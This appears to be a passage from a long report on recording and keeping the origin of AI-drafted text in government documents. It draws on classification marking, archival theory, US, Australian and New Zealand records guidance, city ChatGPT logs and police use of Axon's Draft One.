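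The W3C standard counts against the any-source rule, because a document derives from a source it used only if that source influenced the result. Its example is a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, if the colleague had read the residents' summary but drawn on none of it, the board paper would not derive from it.

The other feature is that derivation does not automatically pass down a chain. Klyne (2011), in *PROV-ISSUE-56 (derivation-definition-does-not-imply-transitivity)*, gave the working group a counterexample, which can be illustrated with the board paper. The paper derives from the AI-drafted forecast. A later maintenance schedule derives from the board paper but uses only the engineer's section on the vans. Nothing in the schedule depends on anything a model wrote, yet the any-source rule would mark it. Groth (2013), in *Re: prov-o rec confusion*,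 told a user that the group could not agree on whether derivation should pass down such chains. The group therefore did not make the general relation transitive, and it invited people who needed a transitive version to define their own.

### How secrecy markings pass from document to document

American government offices have long had a rule for carrying classification marks forward. The classification system has run "largely unchanged for over seventy years", according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The current requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*. A writer puts a symbol before each paragraph, from (U) for unclassified to (TS) for top secret, and the whole document takes the highest level of any paragraph in it.

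Classification marking combines the any-source and passage rules. A clerk uses the overall mark to choose the right safe for the document, and a later writer uses the paragraph marks to see which parts can go into an unclassified paper. If a bullet point is more secret than the paragraph around it, it gets its own symbol and the paragraph keeps the lower one.

Someone who reuses classified information must carry its markings into the new document. This applies even if they reword the information, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Derivative classification* covers "incorporation, paraphrasing, restatement, or generation in new form". The writer must also name the source and its date on a "Derived From" line. If there are several sources, the line reads "Multiple Sources" and the writer attaches a list. Anyone who later draws on that document must cite it by name instead of writing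 "Multiple Sources" again, so that a reader can trace the information back one document at a time.

An office could adopt the "Derived From" line immediately. In the earlier chain of six documents, the councillor's report credited the fuel claim to the board. With a source line on each document, a sceptical reader could have traced the claim back through the briefing and the board paper to the memo, even if every other mark was missing.

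The American rules also cover material that people can't mark properly, and bar staff from using an unmarked wiki or blog as a source for classifying something else. The department's equivalent would be to treat text of unknown origin as "origin unknown", not as human writing. *Derivative Classification*, an older Defense Department regulation, recommended that drafters mark paragraphs and record their sources while still drafting. That is also when an analyst can best remember which ideas came from a chatbot.

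### How often people get the markings wrong

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, have counted the errors. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) brings together reviews at 13 agencies in 2013 and 2016, covering 3,797 documents and emails. (CIGIE is the inspectors general's joint council.)

| Agency and year | What the inspectors checked | Share with errors |
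|---|---|---|
| Defense, 2013 | Documents | 70% |
| Defense, 2016 | Documents | 63% |
| Defense, 2013 | Emails | 100% |
| Defense, 2016 | Emails | 85% |
| Energy, 2013 | Documents and emails | 65% |
| Treasury, 2016 | Classification decisions | 90% |
| Health and Human Services, 2013 | Documents | 10% |

At the US Agency for International Development, paragraph markings alone had an error rate of 86% in 2016. The good result at Health and Human Services is based on only 30 documents.

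Many of these errors were small. Some Defense Department documents cited an executive order that a newer one had replaced, while about 10% of the 2013 sample had the wrong classification. An earlier review by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found a similar pattern. *Managing Sensitive Information* reports at least one marking error in 92 of 111 documents, but GAO questioned the classification itself in 29. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, objects in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* that counting faulty markings treats secrecy as a matter of procedure and ignores what the government classifies and why. A count of missing AI marks would also miss problems with content, because an office could mark every paragraph correctly and still sign a bad forecast.

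Other kinds of marking have gone wrong for similar reasons. Treasury staff may have left email markings incomplete because they lacked time, thought them unimportant, or didn't realise that forwarding a message counted as a classification decision. Transport Department staff left some papers improperly marked because they didn't expect the papers to leave the agency. An audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that several divisions had recorded classifications as original decisions when they had carried them over from existing material.

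Marking software helped in some places and caused errors in others. The Defense Department's inspectors thought marking tools might partly explain the improvement in its email markings by 2016. But in 2013 they had found that people often accepted a tool's default marking without considering the content. One Energy Department email system gave every message the highest marking it allowed.

When staff misjudged, they tended to classify too much. Justice Department staff told inspectors that they would "err on the side of caution" and classify when in doubt, and some pointed out that nothing happened to people who classified too much. Five of the 13 inspectors general found over-classification in 2013, and three still found it in 2016. In 2025, the Information Security Oversight Office still called the problem "longstanding".

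These agencies made many mistakes despite formal rules, training and inspections. A city office that asks busy staff to mark AI paragraphs by hand should expect many too, though perhaps from marking too little rather than too much. Officials risk very little by over-classifying a memo, but an analyst who declares AI use risks losing some of the manager's trust, so doubtful cases would tend to go unmarked.

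### Where the comparison with secrecy breaks down

Information is secret because officials decided to protect it, and officials can reverse that decision. An incident in March 2025 shows how broad that power is. The head of US Central Command emailed the Secretary of Defense details of planned air strikes in Yemen. The email was marked secret at the top and bottom, but its paragraphs were not marked individually. The next day, the Secretary sent some of the same information to a Signal group chat that included a journalist. He later said he had used details that were either not classified or safe to declassify, and had made an "unclassified summary".

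The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense’s Reported Use of a Commercially Available Messaging Application* (2025) accepted that the Secretary had the authority to decide what needed classification, though it found that he had broken the department's rules by sending nonpublic information from a personal phone over an unapproved app. His decision could change the information's classification, but no official can change the fact that a language model wrote the fuel forecast.

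The original classifier also normally sets a date for declassification, and a derived document takes the longest period among its sources. An AI origin has no such date, because a machine-written forecast will still be machine-written in 25 years.

Secrecy levels are ordered, so it makes sense for a derived document to take the highest level among its sources. AI marks have no such order, since "AI drafted it and a person rewrote it" is neither higher nor lower than "a person drafted it and AI rewrote it". Marking too much when in doubt isn't safe either. Restricting a harmless paragraph at least protects the secret one beside it, but an AI mark on a section an engineer wrote protects nothing, and may lead a manager with half an hour for review to spend less of it on an AI-written forecast.

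### Whether a human check should replace the mark

The case for the clearing rule starts with readers' need to know whether they can rely on a text. Suppose the board receives a summary of residents' comments that an officer has compared with the originals. A mark that stays on after that check draws attention away from text that nobody has checked, and may make readers trust the writer less even though the work was done properly. A removable mark might also encourage checking, since the analyst could then remove the mark. Resnik and Hosseini, whom Xexéo cites, argue against indiscriminate disclosure. They think disclosure should depend on whether the AI use was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. Someone could argue that once an expert has verified a passage, its origin is no longer relevant.

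But the managers who reviewed budgets and job descriptions for errors overlooked nearly six in ten of them, and under the clearing rule their approval would have removed the marks from those errors too. The rule also rewards people who only claim to have checked. An analyst who can remove an unwelcome mark with one click may do so before phoning the supplier.

The strongest reason to keep the mark is that it lets staff trace AI-drafted text later. Suppose the department has 10,000 paragraphs on file, AI drafted 3,000 of them, and staff have checked and cleared 90% of those. The department then learns that a faulty version of the model drafted 200 of the AI-drafted paragraphs. If it kept the marks and recorded checks beside them, a search finds all 200. If checks replaced the marks, a search finds about 20. The other 180, which staff checked before anyone knew what fault to look for, are somewhere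 among 9,700 unmarked paragraphs.

An office can remove the yellow highlighting from a checked passage and keep the passage's origin in a searchable record. This addresses most of the case for clearing, which concerns what readers see, and most of the case against it, which concerns what the office can still find out. The relations in W3C's vocabulary describe past events, so a check adds an event to a passage's history without deleting the one that produced the passage. Xexéo's separate codes for generation and evaluation allow the same thing. Some stigma may remain if colleagues can look up the record, but losing the ability to trace a fault would be worse.

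Records of origin and checking should also pass to new documents in different ways. A conclusion depends on AI if *any* claim it needs came from AI. It rests on checked claims only if somebody has checked *all* of them, and even then somebody has to make sure the conclusion follows from them. Editing a passage cancels its check but not its record of origin. A check can also become out of date when the passage is copied, so the copy should keep the date of the check, the name of the checker and what they compared the passage with.

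For the board paper, this means 350 words have origin records, and 250 of those also have the officer's check. The manager sees yellow only on the fuel forecast. The recommendation gets no AI mark, because the colleague wrote it, but it gets a note that says "Depends on the fuel forecast, which nobody has checked." Writing such notes for every sentence would be excessive, but a recommendation to spend money warrants one. If the supplier later confirms the 4%, the colleague can update the note, and the department can still find the forecast in November.

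## What records practice asks institutions to keep

The transport department's records of origin and checking are useful only if they still exist when somebody needs them, and offices throw away far more than they keep. Records managers, who decide what to discard and when, had rules for drafts and working notes long before language models existed. Those rules will largely determine whether anyone can find the original AI draft of the fuel forecast in five years.

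The rules rest partly on diplomatics, the study of how documents come into being and what makes them trustworthy. Scholars developed it to expose forged charters, and its methods depend on examining a document's form closely. In *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, Duranti (2022) writes that even the colour of the parchment can help identify the type of a medieval papal record. Near-transparent white suggests a privilege, and yellow an executive order.

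### Who is the author of an AI-drafted letter?

In spring 2025, Mayor Cassie Franklin of Everett, Washington, sent Congressman Rick Larsen a letter urging him to support a bill that would make it easier for cities to buy police drones. The city's chat logs, reported in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025), show that ChatGPT produced the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt by a member of the mayor's administration. The letter didn't mention this, and Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her.

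Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, has spent decades applying diplomatics to modern office records. In her 1990 article *Diplomatics*, she writes that no document can exist without an author, an addressee and a writer. One person can fill more than one of these roles, and a "person" can be an organisation. Her 2022 lecture adds an originator and a creator, and she wants the metadata of every digital record to name all five.

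| Role | Meaning | In the Everett letter |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Whoever has the authority to issue the document, or in whose name it goes out | The City of Everett |
| Writer | Whoever is responsible for its content and wording | Mayor Franklin |
| Originator | Whoever owns the digital account that generated the record | Possibly a member of staff |
| Addressee | Whoever the document is for | Representative Larsen |
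| Creator | Whoever's archive the record belongs to | The City of Everett |

The city is the author because a mayor normally writes on a city's behalf. If Franklin had formally delegated the wording to the member of staff, that person would be the writer. Of the five terms, "originator" has the least settled meaning. *What Is a Record in the Traditional Environment?*, an earlier template from Duranti's research project, InterPARES, treats it as a modern term for the writer. The newer meaning is more useful here, since a letter may come from an account that belongs to neither the mayor nor the city.

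The table does not include ChatGPT. In 1990 some archivists wanted the designers of electronic systems to share authorship of the records those systems helped to make. Duranti disagreed, comparing a spreadsheet that calculates the tax on a sale with an accountant who does the same sum under office rules. When someone types a letter in WordPerfect, a popular word processor of the time, "the author of the letter is not WordPerfect", because software is an instrument of somebody's will.

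Unlike WordPerfect, ChatGPT supplied arguments for buying drones, so its part in the Everett letter was closer to that of a secretary who composes a reply from a few words of instruction. But in diplomatics, the writer is whoever is accountable for the wording, so a secretary isn't the writer unless somebody has given the secretary authority over it. A language model cannot be accountable for anything, so it isn't the writer even if it chose every word.

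This settles who is responsible for the letter, but the answer would be the same if Franklin had typed it herself. Duranti uses the example of Charles II of England to distinguish documentary truth from historical truth. Legally, the king was the author of everything done in his name, but historians had to learn from other sources that he knew nothing about many of those acts and opposed some of them. A chat log served as that other source for the Everett letter.

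### Why an authentic record can be unreliable

A record is authentic if it is what it claims to be and nobody has tampered with it. It is reliable if people can treat it as standing for the facts it describes. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Duranti makes reliability depend only on whether the record's form is complete, which usually means that it has a date and a signature, and on how much control there was over the procedure that produced it. In *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records* (2007), Duranti treats accuracy, meaning whether the content is correct, as a separate quality.

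The budget memo could have any of these qualities without the others.

| What happened to the memo | Authentic | Reliable | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager signed it, nobody checked the forecast, and fuel costs happened to fall by 4% | Yes | No | Yes |
| The analyst followed the office's checking procedure, but the supplier's own forecast was wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| The analyst's check was sound, but somebody later changed "4%" to "14%" | No | Only the original | No |

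A record's reliability is a matter of degree. Duranti compares a memo that goes through a records office with one that a manager emails straight to an employee. Both are originals, but a reader can act on the one from the records office and ought to verify the other. A record is more reliable when the rules for making it are more detailed and people follow them more routinely.

A signed C2PA manifest on the memo would support its authenticity but not its reliability, because an electronic seal or time stamp on a carelessly made message only proves that the message is intact. Duranti complained in 1995 that organisations were spending their effort on seals while computers had brought about "the sloppiest records creation ever". An archivist cannot make an unreliable record reliable afterwards. InterPARES Trust quotes a 2008 framework that makes reliability the sole responsibility of whoever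 creates the record. If nobody checked the price of diesel in spring, the forecast remains unchecked however well the archive preserves it.

Digital signatures are also hard to preserve. Their certificates expire after about five years, according to Duranti's lecture, and the signature can't move to a new system with the record. Duranti proposes treating the signature like a seal on an envelope. The archivist verifies the signature when the record arrives, removes it, and notes in the metadata that the record had a valid signature.

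By these standards, a draft is usually weak evidence, because it is incomplete by definition and people make drafts without following a set procedure. Duranti allows an exception for official drafts that are dated, initialled and routinely approved, which can be as reliable as the finished document. The original AI draft of the fuel forecast has none of these marks, so nobody should use it as evidence about fuel prices. But a log that automatically saves every reply could be very reliable evidence of what the model produced. An auditor who wants to know where the 4% came from needs the draft, however bad the forecast was.

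### Paradata: a record of how the record was made

The tool doesn't fit any of Duranti's five roles. Duranti still thought it important to know which systems people used and how those systems worked, but treated them as part of the procedure for making records. Archivists now call that sort of information paradata. InterPARES Trust AI, an international research project that Duranti leads, studies how archives can use AI without making records less trustworthy. The project runs from 2021 to 2026 (Duranti 2025, *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*). *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability*, by project researchers Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues, proposes defining paradata as information about the procedures and tools people used to create and process something, and about the people who carried out those procedures.

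The memo's metadata would include its title, date and file number. Its paradata would include the model and version, the prompt, the spreadsheet the analyst uploaded, who rewrote the overspend paragraph, and what the analyst asked the fuel supplier.

The word "paradata" came from survey research. According to *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023), the sociologist Mick Couper realised in the late 1990s that a computer questionnaire could record keystrokes, cursor movements and scrolling as well as answers, and that these might reveal a badly written question. Specialists in digital reconstructions of ancient buildings later borrowed the term for notes on which parts of a model rest on evidence and which on guesswork. A viewer can't tell this from the finished picture, just as the manager can't tell from the finished memo which sentences have a source.

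Not everyone thinks the new word is necessary. An expert panel called the boundary with metadata "meaningful, but nebulous", and one critic quoted by Cameron and colleagues called it a "distinction without a difference". For an office, having somewhere to put the information matters more than what it is called. A more practical limitation is that the archivists were mainly thinking of AI that sorts or describes records already in an archive. Their definition covers creating a document, but they say much less about which details of a drafting session are worth keeping. For that, an office has to turn to government rules.

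### The United States: it depends what happens to the draft

The US National Archives issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* to federal agencies on 21 August 2026. Under the Act, a document is a federal record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and has preserved it, or should, as evidence of what the government did or for the information in it. A chatbot's reply becomes a record only through what staff do with it, such as circulating it, relying on it in a decision or saving it in an agency system for official use.

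The National Archives considers an agency to have "received" text in its ChatGPT or Claude account only if somebody downloads or captures it and uses it officially. Prompts are likely to be records if the agency has saved them in its own system and staff have shared them or used them for more than personal convenience. Rough notes and preliminary drafts that nobody circulated can be non-records, which staff may delete without an approved schedule (the document that fixes how long an agency must keep each kind of record).

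Whether a log of AI use is a federal record can depend on how it is used. In one of the National Archives' scenarios, an employee switches on a chatbot's history while researching a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers. The history is probably not a record. In another, an agency logs everything its staff do with AI, suspects one of them of misuse, and takes that person's log as evidence. That log then becomes a federal record, although its contents have not changed.

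Even drafts that count as records may not last long. An agency can destroy a "transitory" record as soon as the record is no longer useful. These are records it needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. It can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to make another record, once the later record exists. Staff choose the retention schedule for a finished document by its type, and the National Archives calls the use of AI "secondary", so an AI-drafted report follows the schedule for reports.

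This approach has some merit, since a bad forecast does the same damage whoever wrote it, and agencies have never kept every discarded note or draft. But an official who threw away a draft could still explain what was in it. The model behind an AI draft may no longer be available, and Zindulka and colleagues found that after a week people can confuse an AI's ideas with their own. The approach is also slightly circular, because an agency that never captures its prompts has few that count as records. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight.

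The guidance sets a minimum, and each agency decides what else its business requires it to keep. For example, an agency could require its freedom-of-information staff to keep the prompts they use to search for documents, in case they later have to describe the search in court. Some state rules are stricter. In Indiana, anything an employee does with AI as part of the job is a public record, even on a personal account, according to the Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management*. In North Carolina, state retention requirements apply to both prompts and outputs, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*.

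### Australia and New Zealand: it depends what the draft was for

Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, any AI content that an Australian federal agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record. Agencies don't have to keep all of it. Most AI drafts count as working papers, which staff can delete under "normal administrative practice", the ordinary permission to throw away routine material.

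An agency must keep any "major draft", meaning an AI draft that contributed significantly to an important, high-risk or sensitive document, or that shows how somebody reached a decision. Even a draft of a routine document can qualify if it was good enough to need little further work. This is sensible, because more of the finished text then came from the model.

Staff can usually delete prompts. But if the agency keeps an AI output as a record, it may also have to keep the prompts and other inputs to show how the output was produced, and it should link them to the output. If it can't capture them for technical reasons, it should at least note the sources in the metadata. If its own risk assessment finds that the prompts are necessary evidence and it has no way to keep them, it may need to reconsider using AI for the task. The American guidance has no similar step.

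The Australian archives also require a mark when an agency files AI output as a final record without anybody reviewing it, such as an automatic transcript of a meeting. The title or notes should state that the record is AI-generated and unconfirmed. This label is unusually informative because it covers both where the text came from and whether anyone checked it. But it applies only to unreviewed text, so even a manager's cursory reading makes it unnecessary. Like the clearing rule, it is therefore little help to anyone who has to trace the text later.

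The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) recommends a warning or notice on documents generated with AI, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. It tells organisations to record the software and data sources, and requires a person to check automated notes before they circulate as minutes. Under the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping*, by contrast, AI drafts follow the same rules as other drafts.

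New Zealand's guidance stands out for including records of staff review. When an adviser drafts a document with AI and then edits it, the New Zealand Government lists four things that may need to be kept: the final version, the AI draft if it contributed meaningfully, the prompt if people need it to understand the result, and documentation that staff reviewed and approved the text. These examples are meant to encourage good habits and don't replace formal advice. Archives New Zealand's *Atamai hangahanga me ngā mauhanga tūmatanui* gives the reason for recording AI use: the process behind a record affects how people later understand it.

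| | AI draft | Prompts | Mark on the finished document | Record of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Can go if nobody circulated it, or once the next record exists | Can go unless the agency captures and uses them | No specific rule | No rule specific to AI |
| Australian federal agencies | Stays if it shaped an important document or decision | Usually go, but some stay as evidence | Required if nobody reviewed the text | No rule specific to AI |
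| New Zealand | May need to stay if it contributed meaningfully | May need to stay if they explain the result | No specific rule | May need to stay |
| Western Australia | Same rules as the activity it belongs to | Same rules as the activity they belong to | Recommended for all AI-generated documents | No specific rule, but a person must check minutes |

### One policy brief, five years later

Suppose a national transport ministry is deciding whether to cut a subsidy for rural buses. An analyst uploads a spreadsheet to a chatbot and types six prompts. The chatbot returns a 1,500-word draft brief with a forecast that fuel costs will fall by 4% a year. The analyst rewrites a third of the draft before showing it to anyone, but keeps the forecast. The analyst then phones a fuel supplier, who thinks 4% is optimistic, and writes this in a notebook. A manager comments on the second version and approves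 the third by email. The minister reads the brief and cuts the subsidy.

Fuel costs rise instead. Five years later, an auditor wants to know where the forecast came from and whether anyone questioned it. The table shows what the auditor would probably find if the ministry followed either the American or the Australian guidance, had no stricter rules of its own, and deleted everything it was allowed to. It assumes that policy briefs must be kept for more than five years.

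| Material | Under the US guidance | Under the Australian guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The six prompts | Gone, because they never left the chatbot | Probably there, with a link to the draft |
| Original AI draft | Gone | There, as a major draft |
| Second version with the manager's comments | May be gone, as an intermediary record | Probably there, as evidence of the decision |
| Notebook entry about the supplier | Probably gone, as a personal note | Should be there, but easy to miss |
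| Final brief | There | There |
| Approval email | There if the schedule for emails is long enough | There, as a record of the decision |
| AI mark on the brief | None | None, because the analyst reviewed the text |
| Model and version | Probably unknown | Known if staff captured it in the metadata |

Some of these entries are arguable. In the American case, the original AI draft may have become a federal record because the analyst used it for official business. But this makes no difference to the auditor, because the analyst could delete a preliminary draft at any time and an intermediary record as soon as the second version existed.

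The American auditor therefore has a well-written brief, perhaps an email approving it, and a 4% figure with no source. Nothing in the file shows that anyone used AI. The auditor could ask the analyst, but the analyst may have left or may sincerely remember the forecast as their own.

The Australian auditor can compare the AI draft with the final brief and find the same forecast, word for word, in both. The prompts show that nobody asked for a source. If the ministry kept the spreadsheet too, the auditor can confirm that it contained no fuel prices. These records establish where the figure came from but not whether anyone questioned it, because the only evidence of that is in the notebook. The supplier's doubts are the most damaging fact in the case. Of these lists, only New Zealand's has a specific entry for review that might have led the analyst to file them.

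The difference also depends on a judgement staff made five years earlier. If they had treated the bus subsidy as routine, they might have deleted the draft and prompts under the Australian guidance too. An American ministry might still have the AI draft by luck, in a backup or a forgotten folder. Neither auditor could search for all the other briefs drafted by the same model version unless the ministry had chosen to record versions.

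### The case for keeping more

An office that doesn't keep its prompts can lose evidence of how a document was written. In March 2025, an employee of the city of Bellingham, Washington, was drafting the requirements for a contract to replace the city's billing software. The employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour one company, VertexOne, over a rival, Origin SmartCity, and later asked it to reword one to exclude the rival "without explicitly saying so". The result went into the final document word for word, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026). VertexOne won with a bid about $1 million higher than Origin SmartCity's.

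At least 16 of the finished document's 350 technical requirements matched ChatGPT's wording exactly, and they read as neutral. Neither an accurate label stating that AI had helped to draft them nor a passage-level mark on all 16 would have hinted at the problem. Only the prompts recorded what the employee wanted. The prompts came to light because journalists obtained the logs through a public records request, and the city then opened an independent investigation. Without the logs there would have been little to investigate. KNKX could not establish how much the AI wording affected the choice, and when it reported the story, investigators had not found the employee responsible for any wrongdoing. Cities don't follow the federal guidance, but under its definitions, prompts that stayed in a ChatGPT account would probably not have been records.

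Keeping drafts also lets an office measure how well its reviewers work. In the Washington logs, staff caught several things ChatGPT had made up, including passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and a state law that does not exist. ChatGPT also repeatedly got percentages wrong while analysing housing costs for Everett's development plan, and an employee noticed. The published plan contained large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text and, as far as Sanford could tell, no factual errors, so somebody who saw only the plan might conclude that the chatbot was accurate.

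Suppose the finished memos of two departments each contain 20 wrong claims. In the transport department, the model made 100 mistakes and reviewers caught 80 of them. In the housing department, the model made 25 and reviewers caught five. Transport needs a better model, and housing needs better reviewing. The finished memos look equally bad, so nobody can tell which department has which problem without the original AI drafts. (These numbers are invented.)

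Labels can't replace logs if people leave them off. Washington state guidance calls for labels on AI-generated government documents, and Everett's July 2024 guidance called for them on material about policy decisions meant for outside audiences. None of the documents that Sanford reviewed had a label. The logs still existed because the software saved them automatically.

### What it costs to keep them

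Storing chat logs is cheap, but somebody has to read each one before releasing it. Journalists asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT conversations and received thousands of pages. Seattle was still sending its records in instalments when they published. Officials had to redact details of an active police investigation and computer code for tracking homeless encampments.

Much of the rest was personal. Employees had asked ChatGPT how to turn down a birthday invitation, how to support a worker with ADHD, and what to write to somebody whose relative was ill. The people they asked about had never agreed to appear in a city's archive, and some had probably never used the chatbot. Detailed paradata raises a similar worry about the writers, because it can include things an auditor has no use for, such as cursor movements. Cameron and colleagues note that software can collect paradata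 without people's knowledge, and that cursor movements alone can predict someone's age and gender fairly accurately.

Staff who expect to see their prompts on the news may also avoid saving them. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude for city work, but the records request produced none of her chats because she hadn't been logged in. She called the work "transitory" and said she now logs in. There is no good evidence on how many officials would deliberately switch to unsaved chats, though an analyst who fears a penalty for declaring AI use has an obvious motive.

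Keeping a log doesn't oblige an office to publish it. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), an article by the lawyer Steve Zansberg, reports that the US housing department withheld prompts it had used in making policy, citing an exemption that protects internal deliberation, and that the city of Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's. But the Texas transport department released many of its employees' conversations. By September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether public records laws require the release of such conversations. Two senior House Democrats now also want records of the president's AI use (Dille (2026), in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*). Courts can decide later who may see an office's logs only if the office has kept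 them.

Logs can also become evidence in court. The National Law Review describes a case in which a court held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a man's exchanges with an AI tool, partly because the tool was not his lawyer. He was the target of a criminal investigation and not a public official, but an office shouldn't assume that a chat about a legal problem will stay confidential.

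Archivists also object to keeping everything. Duranti lists recording too much information and preserving too many duplicates among the causes of unreliable electronic records. An auditor with 40 nearly identical drafts of the bus brief might take days to find the one that matters.

Most of these burdens grow with the number of pages, while most of the benefits come from a small share of the pages. If an office produces 10,000 AI-assisted documents a year, each with 30 pages of chat log, and checking a page for private material takes two minutes, reviewing all the logs for release would take 10,000 hours. The office could instead keep five pages per document, covering the original AI draft and the prompts behind it, for the 500 documents that support a significant decision and a random 200 of the others. Reviewing those 3,500 pages would take about 117 hours. California already treats police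 reports as important enough for this, and requires police to keep the first AI draft.

The 200 randomly chosen drafts are for measuring error rates. If 10% of them contain a serious error, the office can be fairly confident that the rate for all its routine AI drafts is between about 6% and 14%. The New Zealand Government suggests keeping samples of what public chatbots and trial systems produce, and the same would work for memos.

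Tracing a faulty model takes less text per document but must cover more documents. Each of the 10,000 needs one line giving the tool, version and date. A second line recording any check would have preserved the supplier's doubts about the 4%. The office should keep both lines in its records system as well as in the file, because the file can lose its metadata.

An office that relies on a chatbot company to hold any of these records should read its contract first. In the cloud services that Duranti studied, customers owned the files they uploaded, but the provider owned the data it generated about those files, and customers could access that data only if the contract allowed it. Deletion was also unreliable, because providers often removed the links to a file but left the copies on their servers. Without suitable terms, the transport department could lose access to the prompt that produced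 its fuel forecast while the company still had it.

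## Police reports: one case followed from draft to courtroom

American police reports depend on most of these records at once. An AI system drafts the text, an officer edits and signs it, a supervisor approves it, and lawyers may argue over one word of it a year later. The California Public Defenders Association told state legislators that prosecutors usually rely "virtually 100 per cent" on police reports when they file charges. The statement appears in *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became California's law on AI-written reports.

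The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, from Axon, which is also the largest supplier of body cameras to American police.

### From the camera to the signature

Suppose an officer records an argument in a car park, where one man has threatened another. A witness tells the officer, "He didn't have a knife, he had his keys." The officer makes no arrest. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps that follow, but the details of the case are invented to show how one mistake could pass through those steps.

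1. **Transcript.** The audio uploads automatically when the officer stops recording, and speech recognition software transcribes it. The software hears "didn't" as "did".
2. **Selection.** Five minutes later, the officer can open Draft One, choose the recording, and enter the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest.
3. **Notes.** The officer types or dictates extra details. Draft One works them into the narrative but doesn't store them.
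4. **Draft.** A language model writes 300 to 500 words from the transcript and notes, including "The witness stated that the man had a knife." Where the audio lacks a fact, such as what the man looked like, the model leaves a placeholder.
5. **Edits.** The officer fills in the placeholder and corrects anything that looks wrong. The knife doesn't look wrong.
6. **Signature.** The officer types their name under a statement that they reviewed the report in detail, that it matches their recollection, and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy.
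7. **Copying.** The officer pastes the text into the department's records system, which often comes from another company.

A supervisor then approves the report, a prosecutor reads it when deciding whether to charge, and the defence sees it if a charge is filed. Officers in Aurora, Colorado, usually add a step by pasting the draft into Word and editing it there, according to the Denver newspaper Westword.

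No step in this sequence requires anyone to compare the sentence about the knife with the recording. Draft One displays the recording and its transcript beside the draft, so an officer can check. However, when a department creates a new user role, people in that role can by default read transcripts but not play the video or audio. Unless an administrator changes the setting, an officer in that role can check the draft only against a transcript that contains the same mistake.

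That leaves the officer's memory, which the draft may alter. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it, and some of them received a version with false details. Those details damaged their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it. Actively looking for errors or watching the body-camera footage largely prevented this, although *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference summary by the same team, calls the protection "partial". The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there might be harder to mislead. Still, when an officer signs that a report matches their recollection,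 the draft may already have changed that recollection.

Officers can also copy highlighted text 250 characters at a time, up to half the length of the draft, before the signature prompt appears. The sentence about the knife could therefore reach the records system without a signature.

### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants police to stop using AI to write reports, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. The EFF accused Axon of designing Draft One to defeat audits, which is a campaigner's interpretation of the evidence. The main fact behind the accusation, that Draft One did not keep the original AI draft, came from Axon itself. Once an officer had pasted the text elsewhere and closed the browser tab, no record distinguished the model's words from the officer's.

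An Axon product manager had said at a round table that the company did not store drafts, "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. He added that customers would not have to worry about stray copies. A colleague said that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. After the investigation appeared, an Axon spokesperson told Ars Technica that Draft One works strictly from the audio transcript and has safeguards, including mandatory human decisions and transparency about its use (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*).

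The worry about stray copies is reasonable because a police narrative can name victims and witnesses, and a department may later have to seal or delete it. The word-processor comparison is weaker because an officer who accepted a model's sentence may not know where its claim came from. The headaches consist of giving courts and defendants evidence about how the police wrote the report.

EFF also asked departments which reports had started as AI drafts. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires a disclosure at the bottom of each such report, so its staff searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of Axon's most promoted customers, could not produce a list and replied that the reports "are not searchable."

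The report could be identified as AI-assisted because one line in its body remained after the text was pasted into the records system. The line didn't specify which passages AI wrote or record any checks. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, another department had trouble identifying AI-assisted reports because its officers mixed AI text with their own.

Axon could list the police reports drafted with its Draft One software, which some of its customers couldn't do. When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports in August 2024, an Axon representative first told the department to go through each user's log. The company then exported the list from its own internal tracking.

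Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of a department's users, so Lafayette should now be able to list at least its drafts. A department that requires a label could compare that list with a keyword search for the label to count the reports that lack it, though nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Two laws and a refusal

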